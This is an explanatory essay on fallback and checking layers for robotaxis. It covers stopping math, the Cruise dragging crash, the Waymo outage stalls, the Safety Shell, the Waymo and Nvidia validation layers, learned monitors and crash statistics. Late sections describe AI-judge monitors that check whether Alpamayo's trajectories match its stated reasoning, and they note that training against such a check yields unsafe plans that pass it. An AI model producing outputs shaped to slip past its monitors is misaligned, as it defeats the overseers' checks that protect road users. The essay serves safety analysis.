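Suppose a robotaxi is traveling at 15 m/s, and a human-driven car is following 15 meters behind at the same speed. The fallback layer brakes at 8 m/s², and the robotaxi stops in about 14 meters. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes at 7 m/s². The following car needs almost 39 meters to stop but has only 29, so it hits the robotaxi at about 11.5 m/s (26 mph). If the robotaxi had braked at 3 m/s², both cars would have stopped safely. Under RSS, the driver behind is responsible because 15 meters was too close, but the passengers can be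 hurt regardless of who is responsible.

A car can still be in a dangerous place after it stops. Törngren and colleagues give the examples of the left lane of a highway and a tunnel, and *The Safety Shell* adds a railway crossing. In its *Investigation* of Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, NHTSA looked into cars that braked too hard or became immobilized, and concluded that both problems can increase the risk of a crash. Its file lists four hard-braking crashes with injuries.

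A stopped car can also endanger people who aren't near it, for example by blocking an ambulance. After a collision, someone may be lying under or beside the car.

The fallback layer must move a car off railway tracks but keep it still if a person is underneath. It therefore must detect which situation the car is in, which requires some of the perception and judgment that a simple layer was meant to work without.

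### Verifying the stop in advance

Pek and Althoff's fail-safe trajectory method addresses part of the problem by computing a fallback before the car needs it. The car executes a new part of its plan only if a verified stop remains possible afterward.

Suppose a car is traveling at 15 m/s and the checker has verified that the next 40 meters of road will stay clear. Braking at 4 m/s², the car needs 28.1 meters to stop. The planner proposes to continue at the same speed for half a second, which uses 7.5 meters and leaves 32.5. The car can still stop in that distance, so the checker accepts. The planner then proposes another half second at 15 m/s. If the checker has not verified any more road, this would leave only 25 meters, which is too short to stop, so the checker rejects the proposal. The car carries out the stop that the checker verified in the previous step and comes to rest with 4.4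 meters to spare.

If the car starts with a verified stop and never gives one up without having another, availability holds for the whole trip.

*The Safety Shell* uses a related quantity, the last safe intervention time. This is how long the car can keep following a trajectory before it must switch to an emergency maneuver. For a straight road with clear distance $D$, speed $v$ and braking rate $b$, it is

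$$t_L = \frac{1}{v}\left(D - \frac{v^2}{2b}\right)$$

In the example, with 40 meters clear, the car has about 0.8 seconds left.

The strength of the guarantee depends on where the car stops. A checker that tests only for collisions with traffic ahead would pass a stop on railway tracks. A developer can require the car to verify that there is space to stop on the far side of a crossing before entering it, as careful human drivers do. But a similar rule requiring every escape on a highway to end on a shoulder would keep the car off any stretch without one. To use those stretches, the developer would have to accept a stop in a live lane as the escape and make a weaker claim about its safety.

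The stored stop also depends on what the car had detected when the stop was verified. If the perception system missed a pedestrian who suddenly appears 10 meters ahead, that stop no longer works, and the car may have no other safe fallback.

### A pullover with a pedestrian under the car

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Cruise (2024) later filed an investigation report with the state regulator, including a root-cause analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

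The pedestrian landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before impact. The pedestrian was then about 21.5 feet ahead of the car, which was traveling at 18.4 miles per hour. Exponent calculated that this was the last moment when braking could have prevented contact. The car started braking about half a second later.

A fail-safe trajectory would probably not have prevented this collision, because a pedestrian thrown by a car moves much faster than the method's limits for pedestrians allow. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) argues that the Cruise car could still have been more careful. It had tracked the pedestrian as she stopped in front of the oncoming Nissan, but its software did not account for a possible collision between the two. It had also sped up while she was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived.

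Then the fallback failed. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after impact, and 0.05 seconds later it began to pull over. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software decided whether to stay put or pull out of traffic based partly on where the impact had occurred and how severe it seemed. To locate the impact, it used tracking data from just before the collision. By then the lidar sensors it relied on detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, and the software wrongly placed her at the side of the car. After a side impact, the car was supposed to move to the outermost lane and stop there. It was already in that lane, but the lane's edge was mislabeled on the map, so the software did not accept the position. The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

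The pullover relied on the assumption that the car knew who was around it before it moved. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so a backup computer running the same software would presumably have pulled over too. The fallback also depended on the tracking that had just lost the pedestrian, so this was a common-cause failure as well as a failure of availability.

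A cruder check ended the maneuver. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion, so the wheels turned by different amounts. The software treated this mismatch as a malfunction and brought the car to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact, without ever recognizing that someone was underneath. Koopman notes from the investigation that without this check, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

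Cruise paused its driverless service and recalled the software on 950 cars. It reported that with the update, the car would have stayed where it was after the collision. Cruise, whose fleet had driven just over five million miles, estimated that with the old software a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

Koopman recommends more broadly that, after any detected collision, the car wait briefly for a remote assistant before it moves. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman suspects that the design was partly a response to public criticism of stranded Cruise cars that had blocked traffic earlier.

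### Hundreds of cars waiting for help

Waiting for a remote assistant works only if one is free. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited at intersections for an answer. Fortune (2025) reported that others stopped in the middle of intersections, and drivers had to swerve around them.

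Waymo's data for the state regulator shows 1,593 stoppages, according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news outlet. Waymo told the outlet that just over 800 of its cars had entered the affected area, so each stopped about twice on average. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it probably counted stoppages rather than cars. It also reports that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

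Waymo had about 70 remote assistants. If all were on duty and each request took one minute, they could answer 70 requests a minute. At 80 requests a minute, the queue would grow by 10 every minute, and after an hour a car would wait more than eight minutes for an answer, even if the assistants were as quick and competent as usual. The fallback failed because it depended on only a few cars needing help at once, and the outage put hundreds of cars in the same situation.

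One car that waits 30 seconds at a dark intersection is a nuisance, but hundreds of them can help block a city's streets, which a safety analysis of one car at a time would miss. Counting only crashes would also miss most of the harm, because crash statistics don't include delayed ambulances.

Waymo said it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was smaller. Afterward it began giving its cars information about regional outages so they could cross dark intersections more decisively. At a hearing in March 2026, it also described more training for its emergency hotline staff and a system for prioritizing urgent problems. But SFCTA reports that Waymo declined to say how long the stopped cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators it had per car. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot calculate whether the next surge in requests would overwhelm the operators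 again.

Information about power outages does not help robotaxis in other situations. On July 4, 2026, Waymo cars again stopped in travel lanes, this time among crowds at a fireworks show. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) describes a letter in which the mayor asked for proof that robotaxis can handle major events before companies deploy them.

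Cruise changed its software so that a car would stay put in a situation where it had previously moved, and Waymo changed its software so that cars would stop less. Both changes make sense for the incidents that prompted them. But Waymo's change also weakens the fallback argument, because a car that crosses a dark intersection without human confirmation depends more on its planner.

### What needless interventions cost

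A fallback layer also sometimes intervenes when nothing is wrong, and SafetyNet's fallback layer made the car drive too passively more often than it did without the layer. Whether the benefits of intervening outweigh this drawback depends on the planner as well as the checker.

Suppose a checker catches every unsafe plan but also raises one false alarm per 5,000 miles. If the planner proposes one unsafe plan per 10,000 miles, the checker intervenes three times in that distance, and one of the three interventions is justified. If a better planner proposes only one unsafe plan per million miles, the same checker raises 200 false alarms for each justified intervention, so about 0.5% of its interventions are justified.

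The last column assumes that one in ten unsafe plans would lead to a crash without the checker, and that the checker prevents all of these crashes. It shows the share of false alarms that can cause an equally serious crash before the checker does more harm than good.

| Miles between unsafe plans | Justified interventions per million miles | False alarms per million miles | Share justified | Break-even crash risk per false alarm |
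|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 200 | 33% | 5% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 200 | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 200 | 0.5% | 0.05% |

The checker is worth having with the weakest planner unless more than one false alarm in 20 causes a crash. With the best planner, that limit falls to one in 2,000, and the crash rate from sudden braking in dense traffic might well be higher. So a better planner weakens the case for an intrusive checker unless the checker improves too. For a third of its interventions to be justified with the best planner, the checker could raise only one false alarm per 500,000 miles, a hundredfold improvement.

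This example treats all crashes as equally bad. If the checker mostly prevents deaths and its false alarms mostly cause dented bumpers, a developer can accept many more false alarms. The example also assumes that the checker catches every unsafe plan. Any real checker will miss some, so it will prevent fewer crashes and the limit on false alarms will be stricter.

A developer can also make each false alarm less harmful by having the checker slow the car only a little when a danger is uncertain, instead of braking at 8 m/s². Much more frequent false alarms are then acceptable. But gentle interventions have to start early, when there is less evidence that the danger is real.

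### Switching planners before braking

The Safety Shell, a 2023 research design, is meant to make interventions milder by giving the car several complete planners, each with its own perception. An arbiter checks each planner's trajectory against every planner's perception of the surroundings. It normally uses the developer's preferred planner. If that planner's trajectory leads into danger, the arbiter looks for another planner with a safe one. It uses emergency braking only when no planner has a safe trajectory and time has almost run out.

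The last safe intervention time determines when the arbiter switches planners. In one simulation, the preferred planner estimates that a pedestrian is farther from the road than they really are, while the backup planner detects that the pedestrian is about to cross. At first the car has 1.6 seconds before it must brake hard. The developers had set the backup's threshold at 1.5 seconds, so the arbiter waits in case the preferred planner corrects its mistake. A tenth of a second later, the mistake remains, and the arbiter switches to the backup, which continues the trip safely. Waiting also gives the backup time to correct any mistake of its own.

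*The Safety Shell* compares this design with several others in simulations at 8 to 25 m/s, with deliberately introduced errors. One alternative has a main planner, a single safety checker with its own perception, and a simple emergency stop. Another has one planner whose trajectories must satisfy RSS limits according to three separate perception systems. Each cell gives the share of runs with a collision, then the share in which the car reached its destination in reasonable time.

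| Introduced error | Checker with emergency stop | RSS limits, three perception systems | Safety Shell, two planners | Safety Shell, three planners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main system misses a road user | 0% / 0% | 0% / 50% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Main planner proposes a dangerous trajectory | 0% / 0% | 0% / 50% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Two systems miss the same road user | 100% / 0% | 0% / 50% | 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% |
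| Two systems wrongly predict a merging car | 72% / 0% | 0% / 100% | 72% / 28% | 0% / 94% |

When only the main system was wrong, every design in the table prevented all collisions, and the Safety Shell's advantage was that it let the car continue its trip. When the second perception system reported a nonexistent pedestrian in the lane, cars using the emergency-stop and RSS designs braked at 8 m/s² and never reached the destination. With the Safety Shell, the car always reached the destination, and its peak braking was 0.2 m/s².

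Arbitration did not help when two perception systems missed the same road user. The Safety Shell with two planners hit the road user every time, as did the checker with an emergency stop. Both designs with a third perception system avoided those collisions, but only because the experiment left that system unaffected by the error. The simulations therefore show how much an independent third system helps, but not how likely a third system is to be independent. All the perception systems also predicted motion accurately for three seconds except where an error was introduced, which is far better than real ones do.

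The Safety Shell paper also describes the case where every planner's trajectory and the emergency maneuver lead to immediate danger. The arbiter then picks the emergency maneuver, even when one of the planners' trajectories would do less harm. For example, if the car cannot stop before it reaches a pedestrian but one planner proposes swerving into an empty parked car, the arbiter brakes and hits the pedestrian. The paper leaves a better rule for later work because such a rule would have to weigh harm to different people.

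More recent designs also use a fallback that can do more than brake. The 2026 system of Janssen and colleagues switches to a conventional planner, and Nvidia's arbitration also involves a second driving stack. A fallback that can steer has more options for avoiding danger, but it can also fail in more ways. Janssen and colleagues' conventional planner, for example, steered into trees and fences.

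In a crowded street, the Safety Shell may also find no movement safe enough and leave the car stopped. *The Safety Shell* suggests that a remote operator could then help judge whether the reported obstacles are real. The car would then depend on the same kind of help that ran short in San Francisco.

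## The checking layers disclosed by Waymo and Nvidia

Waymo and Nvidia each pair a planner trained end to end with a separate safety layer that the company has described publicly. The descriptions are brief and give no error rates, but they show roughly which of the four premises each design could satisfy and where an outsider has to guess.

### Waymo's two descriptions

Waymo described its validation layer in December 2025, in the post that introduced the Waymo Foundation Model, and again in August 2026.

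| | December 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What Waymo calls the layer | "separate and rigorous" | "independent" and "AI-based" |
| What it inspects | Trajectories from the planner's generative model | Every trajectory the planner proposes |
| What it checks for | Correctness and safety, in general terms | Physical limits, traffic laws, risk of collision |
| What information it uses | Structured outputs; the world decoder also produces signals for validating trajectories | Not stated |
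| How it works | Not stated | Techniques like reinforcement learning, and reasoning inspired by generative AI |
| What happens to a bad plan | Not stated | The layer acts as a "hard backstop" |

According to Waymo's August description, at least part of the layer is learned. Waymo did not say in December whether it was, and an outside reader guessed in *waymo ai* that it was "presumably not learned". That was a natural guess because ordinary code can compare a trajectory with a list of objects. Waymo does not say whether it rebuilt the layer between the two posts or only described the same one more fully.

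A layer can be both "AI-based" and "hard" if a learned component interprets the scene and fixed code then enforces the limit. A program can reject any trajectory that exceeds the maximum sideways acceleration the tires can take, but traffic law is less simple. If a police officer waves the car through a red light, the system has to recognize that the officer's signal overrides the light before it can apply a rule.

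In another possible design, developers use reinforcement learning to train a network that estimates how likely a trajectory is to end in a collision, and the layer rejects any trajectory whose estimate is above a threshold. The threshold would be strict, but the estimate would be as fallible as any other network's output. Waymo's wording fits both designs, but a safety case would need very different evidence for each.

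Summaries of talks and interviews by Waymo's co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov add little. According to *lessons from dmitri dolgov*, a secondhand summary of his interviews, the structured outputs give Waymo additional validation layers but don't guarantee that every decision is safe. Summify's *Waymo Co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov*, a machine-written summary of a 2026 talk, mentions "tiered fallback architectures" without explaining the tiers.

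### What "independent" can mean

If Waymo's sensor fusion encoder fails to represent a pedestrian, the object list, the planned trajectory and the world decoder's validation signals may all fail to account for that person. A validation layer that relies on the list and the signals will then accept the plan. The vision-language model might still detect the pedestrian in the camera images, but Waymo says such models are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness on their own.

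The layer could be independent in other ways. It could run separate code on a separate computer, so that a crash in the planner's software would not disable it. The planner could also be unable to override it, and engineers could have trained the layer's learned parts on different data. These measures would help against software faults and bad planning, but the layer would still miss the pedestrian.

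Waymo has not said what the decoder's signals contain. They might be forecasts of other road users' movements or the model's confidence in its own trajectory. If a signal can only add a reason to reject a plan, an error in the main model can never make the layer accept a plan it would otherwise have rejected. If a signal can also clear a plan, the layer is less independent of the main model. For example, the lidar might detect something solid-looking ahead that the main model classifies as steam from a manhole. If the layer relies on that label and the label is wrong, the car hits whatever is there. A developer still has a good reason to let signals clear plans, since a car that keeps braking for steam is unpleasant and perhaps dangerous.

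To be fully independent of perception errors, the layer would need its own perception, as in Mobileye's designs. Waymo doesn't mention this in either post. The safest reading of "independent" is therefore that the layer is separate software with separate authority, and the least supported is that it has its own sensors.

### The other premises at Waymo

The August description covers more hazards than the collision checks in most research systems, because it includes traffic law. The layer may not recognize violations reliably, however. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after robotaxis entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The freeway problem resembles the one behind the June recall. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving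 in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that in that case cars had driven past ramp closures into construction sites.

A recall concerns the behavior of the whole car, so it does not show which component failed. But if a layer was checking every trajectory against traffic law at the time, it either accepted these trajectories or rejected them too late. The hand signals are a particular problem because in August, Waymo had used an officer's hand signals as its example of a scene where the vision-language model gives the planner useful hints. If the validation layer uses the same model to interpret the gesture, a single misreading would cause errors in both the planner and the validation layer.

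Waymo has disclosed almost nothing about availability. Waymo's "hard backstop" can presumably block a trajectory, but the company does not describe what the car does instead, or whether the backstop keeps a verified stop ready, as Pek and Althoff's checker does.

The layer's comparison with physical limits is simple enough that engineers could verify it by conventional means, but they could not verify the parts trained by reinforcement learning that way. How much a safety case can rely on proof depends on how the layer's work is divided between the two, which Waymo has not published.

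### Nvidia's second stack

Nvidia sells driving software and computers to carmakers and robotaxi companies. It describes its DRIVE AV software as two stacks side by side. One is "safety-certified" and has its own perception and planning. The other is end-to-end and runs Alpamayo, a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and text and outputs driving actions.

Much of this is driver assistance. DRIVE AV's first production car is the Mercedes-Benz CLA, where it provides what Nvidia calls "Level 2++", a marketing term rather than an SAE level. The human driver still has to supervise. Nvidia presents Level 4 as the goal of the same platform.

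Several robotaxi projects already use Nvidia's DRIVE Hyperion hardware, but they do not necessarily use its two-stack software. For example, the robotaxis that Uber and Autobrains plan for Munich will run Autobrains' AI on Hyperion, according to Nvidia. The two-stack design therefore has a much shorter record of driverless operation than Waymo's layer. Experience with the CLA would not make up the difference, because a supervising driver can correct mistakes that both stacks miss.

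The design has an advantage in independence because the classical stack's separate perception software may detect a pedestrian whom Alpamayo misses. The two stacks can still fail together if they share cameras or if Nvidia trained both on similar recordings. In its description, Nvidia does not specify whether either is the case or which stack prevails when they disagree.

The classical stack could in principle also steer to the shoulder, which helps with availability, but like Mobileye's Fallback, it lacks the simplicity that Sha intended.

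### Deterministic functions in Halos OS

In June 2026 Nvidia described Halos OS, a software foundation for robotaxis. Its bottom layer is an operating system that complies with ASIL D, the strictest of the four integrity levels in ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in car electronics. The operating system isolates safety-critical functions so that a failure elsewhere cannot reach the vehicle's controls. The top layer contains what Nvidia calls guardrails for AI, which are deterministic, rule-based functions that include automatic emergency braking, collision warning, lane departure warning and blind spot monitoring.

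A deterministic function always produces the same output from the same input, which makes it easier to test and debug, but that output can still be wrong. For example, a deterministic brake function will fail to brake every time it receives an object list that omits the pedestrian. ASIL D covers faults such as a corrupted memory cell or a programming bug, but not performance limits, so a certified operating system can still run a detector that misses people at night.

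Some of the listed functions, such as lane departure warning, are also useful only with a human driver. Emergency braking acts by itself, but in a driver-assistance product it can wait until a crash is almost certain, because the driver is responsible for everything before that. As the fallback for a robotaxi, it would have to act earlier and deal with hazards such as closed lanes. Nvidia says that developers can combine the Halos functions with end-to-end models, including Alpamayo, and it supplies an evaluation framework for building safety cases from Level 2 to Level 4. The safety case for any robotaxi would still have to show that the functions are adequate for driving without a human.

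### Why fault trees break down

Five Nvidia engineers tried to analyze a combined design of this kind in *HySAFE-AI* (Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues, 2025), starting from two traditional safety engineering tools.

A failure mode and effects analysis is a table. Each row lists a component, a way it can fail, and the consequence, such as a brake line that leaks and lengthens the stopping distance. Experts rate how severe the consequence is, how often the failure occurs, and how hard it is to detect, each from 1 to 10, and multiply the three ratings to get the risk priority number. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, such as hitting a pedestrian, and traces back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

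Both tools suit a machine whose parts have known functions. Pitale and colleagues explain why they suit a large neural network badly. A valve is either stuck or not, but a network represents the scene as a long list of numbers, called a latent representation, in which no single entry stands for a pedestrian. Its failures are statistical drifts rather than broken parts, and an engineer cannot trace cause and effect through millions of interacting weights. The network's behavior also depends on the sequence of inputs, so it may handle a scene correctly once and fail another time because of what came before. An ordinary fault tree reduces the whole end-to-end model to a single box labeled "fails", without showing how it fails.

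HySAFE-AI divides the model into parts such as the encoder, the component that refines the latent representation, and the trajectory planner. It adds failure modes specific to AI, such as hallucination, and maps them to traditional failure categories, so a phantom pedestrian counts as an "incorrect value". This requires access to the model's architecture, which an outside assessor may not have. The analysis also names and locates failures without explaining their causes, so each part remains opaque in the way Pitale and colleagues describe.

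The model they analyze is not Nvidia's product. They assembled a reference design from two published research models, one of them Wayve's GAIA-2.

### The drop from 252 to 63

Pitale and colleagues add three components to reduce the risks in the table. A Policy Monitor estimates whether the end-to-end planner is currently reliable, partly by detecting unfamiliar inputs and measuring uncertainty. A Safety Evaluator applies rules and physics to reject unsafe trajectories. An arbitrator then selects the trajectory with the highest confidence among those that pass both checks.

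One of the two highest risks in the table is a phantom obstacle caused by quantization, the rounding of a network's numbers so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Its score was

$$9 \times 7 \times 4 = 252$$

for severity, occurrence and detection. With a Policy Monitor calibrated for the rounded network, the score falls to

$$9 \times 7 \times 1 = 63$$

The severity and occurrence ratings do not change. The whole improvement comes from lowering the detection rating from 4 to 1, the best on the scale. Pitale and colleagues state that the scores are expert judgment, and they report no experiment in which a monitor caught such phantoms. If another expert gave the monitor a detection rating of 3, the score would be 189.

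All eight failure modes in the table get a detection rating of 1 after mitigation, which seems optimistic. Some of the mitigations do not detect anything. For example, training the network to tolerate rounding should make failures rarer and so lower the occurrence rating, but the table records this as better detection. The numbers are useful for deciding what to work on first, but a safety case could not cite them as evidence that the risk fell by three-quarters.

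The revised fault tree has a similar weakness. With the monitors in place, an unsafe outcome requires two or more failures instead of one. This improves safety only if no common cause, such as an unusual scene, produces both the planner's error and the monitor's overconfidence.

### How learned monitors work

The Policy Monitor is a learned monitor. Most monitors of this kind look for signs that the planner is in a situation it cannot handle reliably, rather than checking the trajectory for collisions.

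Out-of-distribution detection tests whether the current input resembles the training data. One method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it. After training on images of ordinary driving, it reconstructs a normal street well and an overturned truck badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar scene. Engineers set the alarm threshold using the errors on normal images, for example at the level that about 5% of those errors exceed.

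Uncertainty estimates come from the model itself or from several versions of it. If five networks trained from different random starting points put a cyclist at 20, 20, 21, 20 and 21 meters, their agreement suggests that the distance is reliable. A spread of 12, 20, 21, 30 and 35 meters suggests that the car should slow down. Uncertainty estimates are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that objects detected with 90% confidence are there about 90% of the time. A monitor calibrated on the full network may be inaccurate for the rounded version that runs in the car, so Pitale and colleagues call for separate calibration.

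Neither signal measures danger. A snow-covered street is unfamiliar but fairly harmless if it is empty, and a pedestrian stepping off a curb is urgent even though the situation is familiar. Five networks can also agree on the wrong answer about an e-scooter if their training data included none.

*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) tested a different check on Alpamayo 1.5, an open Nvidia model with 10 billion parameters. Before each trajectory, which covers the next 6.4 seconds, Alpamayo generates a short explanation such as "keep distance to the lead vehicle". A monitor then checks whether the trajectory matches the explanation. If the explanation says the car will stay in the lane but the trajectory turns into the curb, the monitor can detect the error without determining whether the explanation or the trajectory is wrong.

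This would be pointless if the explanation had no connection to the plan, as may be the case for EMMA's rationales. There is some evidence of a connection for Alpamayo. Yu and colleagues cite a study that disturbed the sensor inputs of an earlier Alpamayo model and found that its trajectories shifted 5.3 times as much when its explanation changed as when it did not. They also cite a test in which reasoning causally influenced driving in Alpamayo 1.5 but not in another model, ORION.

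### What the reasoning monitor caught

Yu and colleagues collected 150 explanations and trajectories in a simulator built from real drives and judged them by hand. A third of the explanations were unreliable, mostly because they cited something that was not there, such as a lead vehicle that was actually in the next lane. Among the other 100, the trajectory contradicted the explanation in 26 cases.

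A simple monitor that matched phrases to maneuvers caught only 9 of the 26. The better monitors used an AI model as a judge. At first the judge received the explanation and the trajectory's raw coordinates, and it often mistook a bend in the road for a maneuver. In one case, the explanation called for a nudge to the left and the trajectory ended 6.58 meters to the right of the car's initial heading. But the lane itself curved right. Relative to the center of the lane, the car had moved from 0.96 meters right to 0.54 meters left, just as the explanation said. When Yu and colleagues added positions relative to the lane, every judge improved:

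| Judge, with lane positions | Contradictions caught (of 26) | Consistent plans flagged (of 74) | Safe plans flagged (of 91) | Median time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | 18 | Not measured |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 21 | 3.75 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 32 | 30.5 s |
| Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 38 | 0.10 s |

Contradictory trajectories were unsafe more often than consistent ones, at 7 of 26 (27%) compared with 2 of 74 (3%). Every judge in the table flagged those same 7 of the 9 unsafe trajectories. One version of an autoencoder monitor caught 3 of the 9, and the other caught none. A rule that checked for road users in the area the car could reach within two seconds caught 4, with 33 false alarms. Yu and colleagues warn that these were simple baselines and that stronger safety monitors might do better.

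The monitor is far from ready to be a robotaxi's fallback layer. Even the best judge raised 18 false alarms on 91 safe plans, which would be intolerable if each one caused hard braking. Alpamayo plans ten times a second, so a judge that takes 3.75 seconds can check only about one plan in 38. Jev, a model that outputs probabilities instead of text, was nearly fast enough but raised the most false alarms. With Qwen as the judge, requiring two contradictions in a row raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but reduced the share of contradictions caught from 88% to 60%.

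The researchers also excluded from the test 50 cases whose explanations they had identified by hand as unreliable. Those cases included 8 of the 17 unsafe trajectories in the full set. In a driverless car, nobody can filter out unreliable explanations, and a trajectory that follows a mistaken explanation passes the check. In a separate set of 15 unsafe plans from hazardous scenes, all with reliable explanations, 5 trajectories were consistent with the model's explanations.

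Nvidia had already used reinforcement learning to reward an earlier Alpamayo model when its reasoning agreed with its actions. When a developer uses any check in training, including this one, the dangerous plans the model still produces will increasingly be ones that pass the check.

### Who checks the learned checker?

Developers add a checker because they cannot verify a learned planner. If the checker is also learned, they cannot verify it either, and adding a third network to check the second would raise the same problem. Waymo has acknowledged a version of this worry about its Critic, an AI model that reviews driving after the fact. Waymo says that without a good Critic, the planner risks "grading its own homework". But Waymo explained in December that the planner and the Critic both derive from the Waymo Foundation Model, so they share much of their training.

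The usual reply is that judging a plan may be easier than producing one. Sha's sorting program is a clear example, since checking that a list is sorted is much easier than sorting it. A planner has to find one good trajectory among many while balancing progress, comfort and courtesy, whereas a checker only has to accept or reject a given trajectory. The checker can err on the side of caution, and engineers can grade its answers afterward by simulating what would have happened.

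The comparison with sorting fails because the lists contain everything needed to check a sort, whereas a trajectory contains nothing about the pedestrian in its path. The checker has to find the pedestrian, or recognize that a row of cones closes a lane, and neither task is easier for it than for the planner. Checking is easier than planning when the hard part is choosing among options, but about equally hard when the hard part is understanding the scene.

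The results of Yu and colleagues fit this distinction. Most of their judges took far longer to assess a plan than Alpamayo has to produce one, so their job was not obviously easier than the planner's. Better information is what helped them. On a measure that combines missed and false contradictions, where 1 is perfect, Qwen, a small model with 4 billion parameters, scored 0.71 with lane positions, while the much stronger Opus 5.5 scored 0.61 without them.

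A developer can also stop the regress by using a final check that is not learned. In HySAFE-AI, a trajectory must pass both the learned Policy Monitor and the rule-based Safety Evaluator. If the learned monitor wrongly approves a plan, the rules still apply, so adding the monitor cannot cause a dangerous plan to pass and can at worst cause needless interventions. In the safety case, the developer can then rely on verification for the hazards that the rules cover and treat the learned monitor as extra protection. Waymo's physical limits may serve the same purpose if fixed code enforces them and no learned component can switch them off.

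For closed lanes, floodwater and hand signals, though, the learned monitor may be the only protection, so the developer has to measure how many of the planner's own unsafe plans it misses before the safety argument can rely on it. Catching 7 of 9 is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from about 40% to 97%. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of unsafe plans, a developer would need to see it catch about 300 in a row. If the planner proposes one unsafe plan per million miles, that would take 300 million miles of driving, and Waymo's whole fleet had driven only about 200 million by August 2026. Simulation can produce unsafe plans much faster, provided it also reproduces the scenes that the car's perception gets wrong.

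## What crash statistics from the road can establish

Engineers can count crashes even if they cannot verify a learned planner or a learned checker. The statistical argument for a robotaxi's safety has four steps.

1. Count the harmful events, such as injury crashes, that involve the driverless fleet.
2. Divide by the miles the fleet drove without a human driver.
3. Work out how often human drivers have such events on the same kinds of roads.
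4. If the fleet's rate is lower by more than chance could easily explain, infer that the system is at least as safe as human drivers in those conditions.

None of these steps depends on how the car works, so the argument applies to a pure end-to-end system as well as to a modular stack. But it needs enough miles, a fair human benchmark, and software that stays close to the version that drove those miles.

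### How many miles a claim requires

Suppose that a fleet causes $\lambda$ deaths per mile on average and that the deaths occur independently of one another. The probability of no deaths in $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$. A developer with no deaths on record wants to rule out the possibility that its cars are as dangerous as human drivers and have just been lucky. At the usual standard of 95% confidence, that much luck must have a probability of at most 5%:

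$$e^{-\lambda n} \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

After $n$ miles without an event, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate per mile is below $3/n$ (the rule of three).

At a US rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, the developer needs about 240 million miles without a death. If human drivers improved to 1.1, it would need about 270 million. At the 1.26 rate, one death along the way would raise the requirement to about 380 million miles, and three would raise it to about 620 million.

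Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made this calculation well known in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 test cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because it requires nearly 100 deaths. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a much stricter target in the 2017 paper that introduced RSS. They put the human rate at about one death per million hours of driving and wanted a car a thousand times safer. They concluded that a developer would need a billion hours of data, or roughly 30 billion miles. By the rule of three, the developer would need three times as much.

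Both calculations supported the view that road testing alone could never justify a driverless car, and this was true for a handful of test cars. Waymo now reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, about 51 million more than through March. At that pace, its fleet covers 240 million miles in about 14 months, but it would need more than 40 years to cover 8.8 billion and about 150 years to cover 30 billion. Crash statistics from a large fleet might therefore show that it kills people no more often than human drivers do, but not that it is a thousand times safer.

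Less severe crashes are much more common, so comparing their rates takes far fewer miles. On the streets where Waymo drives, human drivers have 0.21 crashes involving a serious injury or death per million miles. A fleet with no such crashes would need about 14 million miles to show that its rate is lower. Human drivers have 3.77 crashes with any reported injury per million miles, so a fleet with none of those would need less than one million.

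### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers on a public data page. It takes its crash counts from reports that companies must file with NHTSA under a Standing General Order, and its human benchmark from police crash records and state mileage data for the same areas. The counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages. The last column gives 95% confidence intervals from an exact Poisson calculation that treats the human rate as known.

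| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

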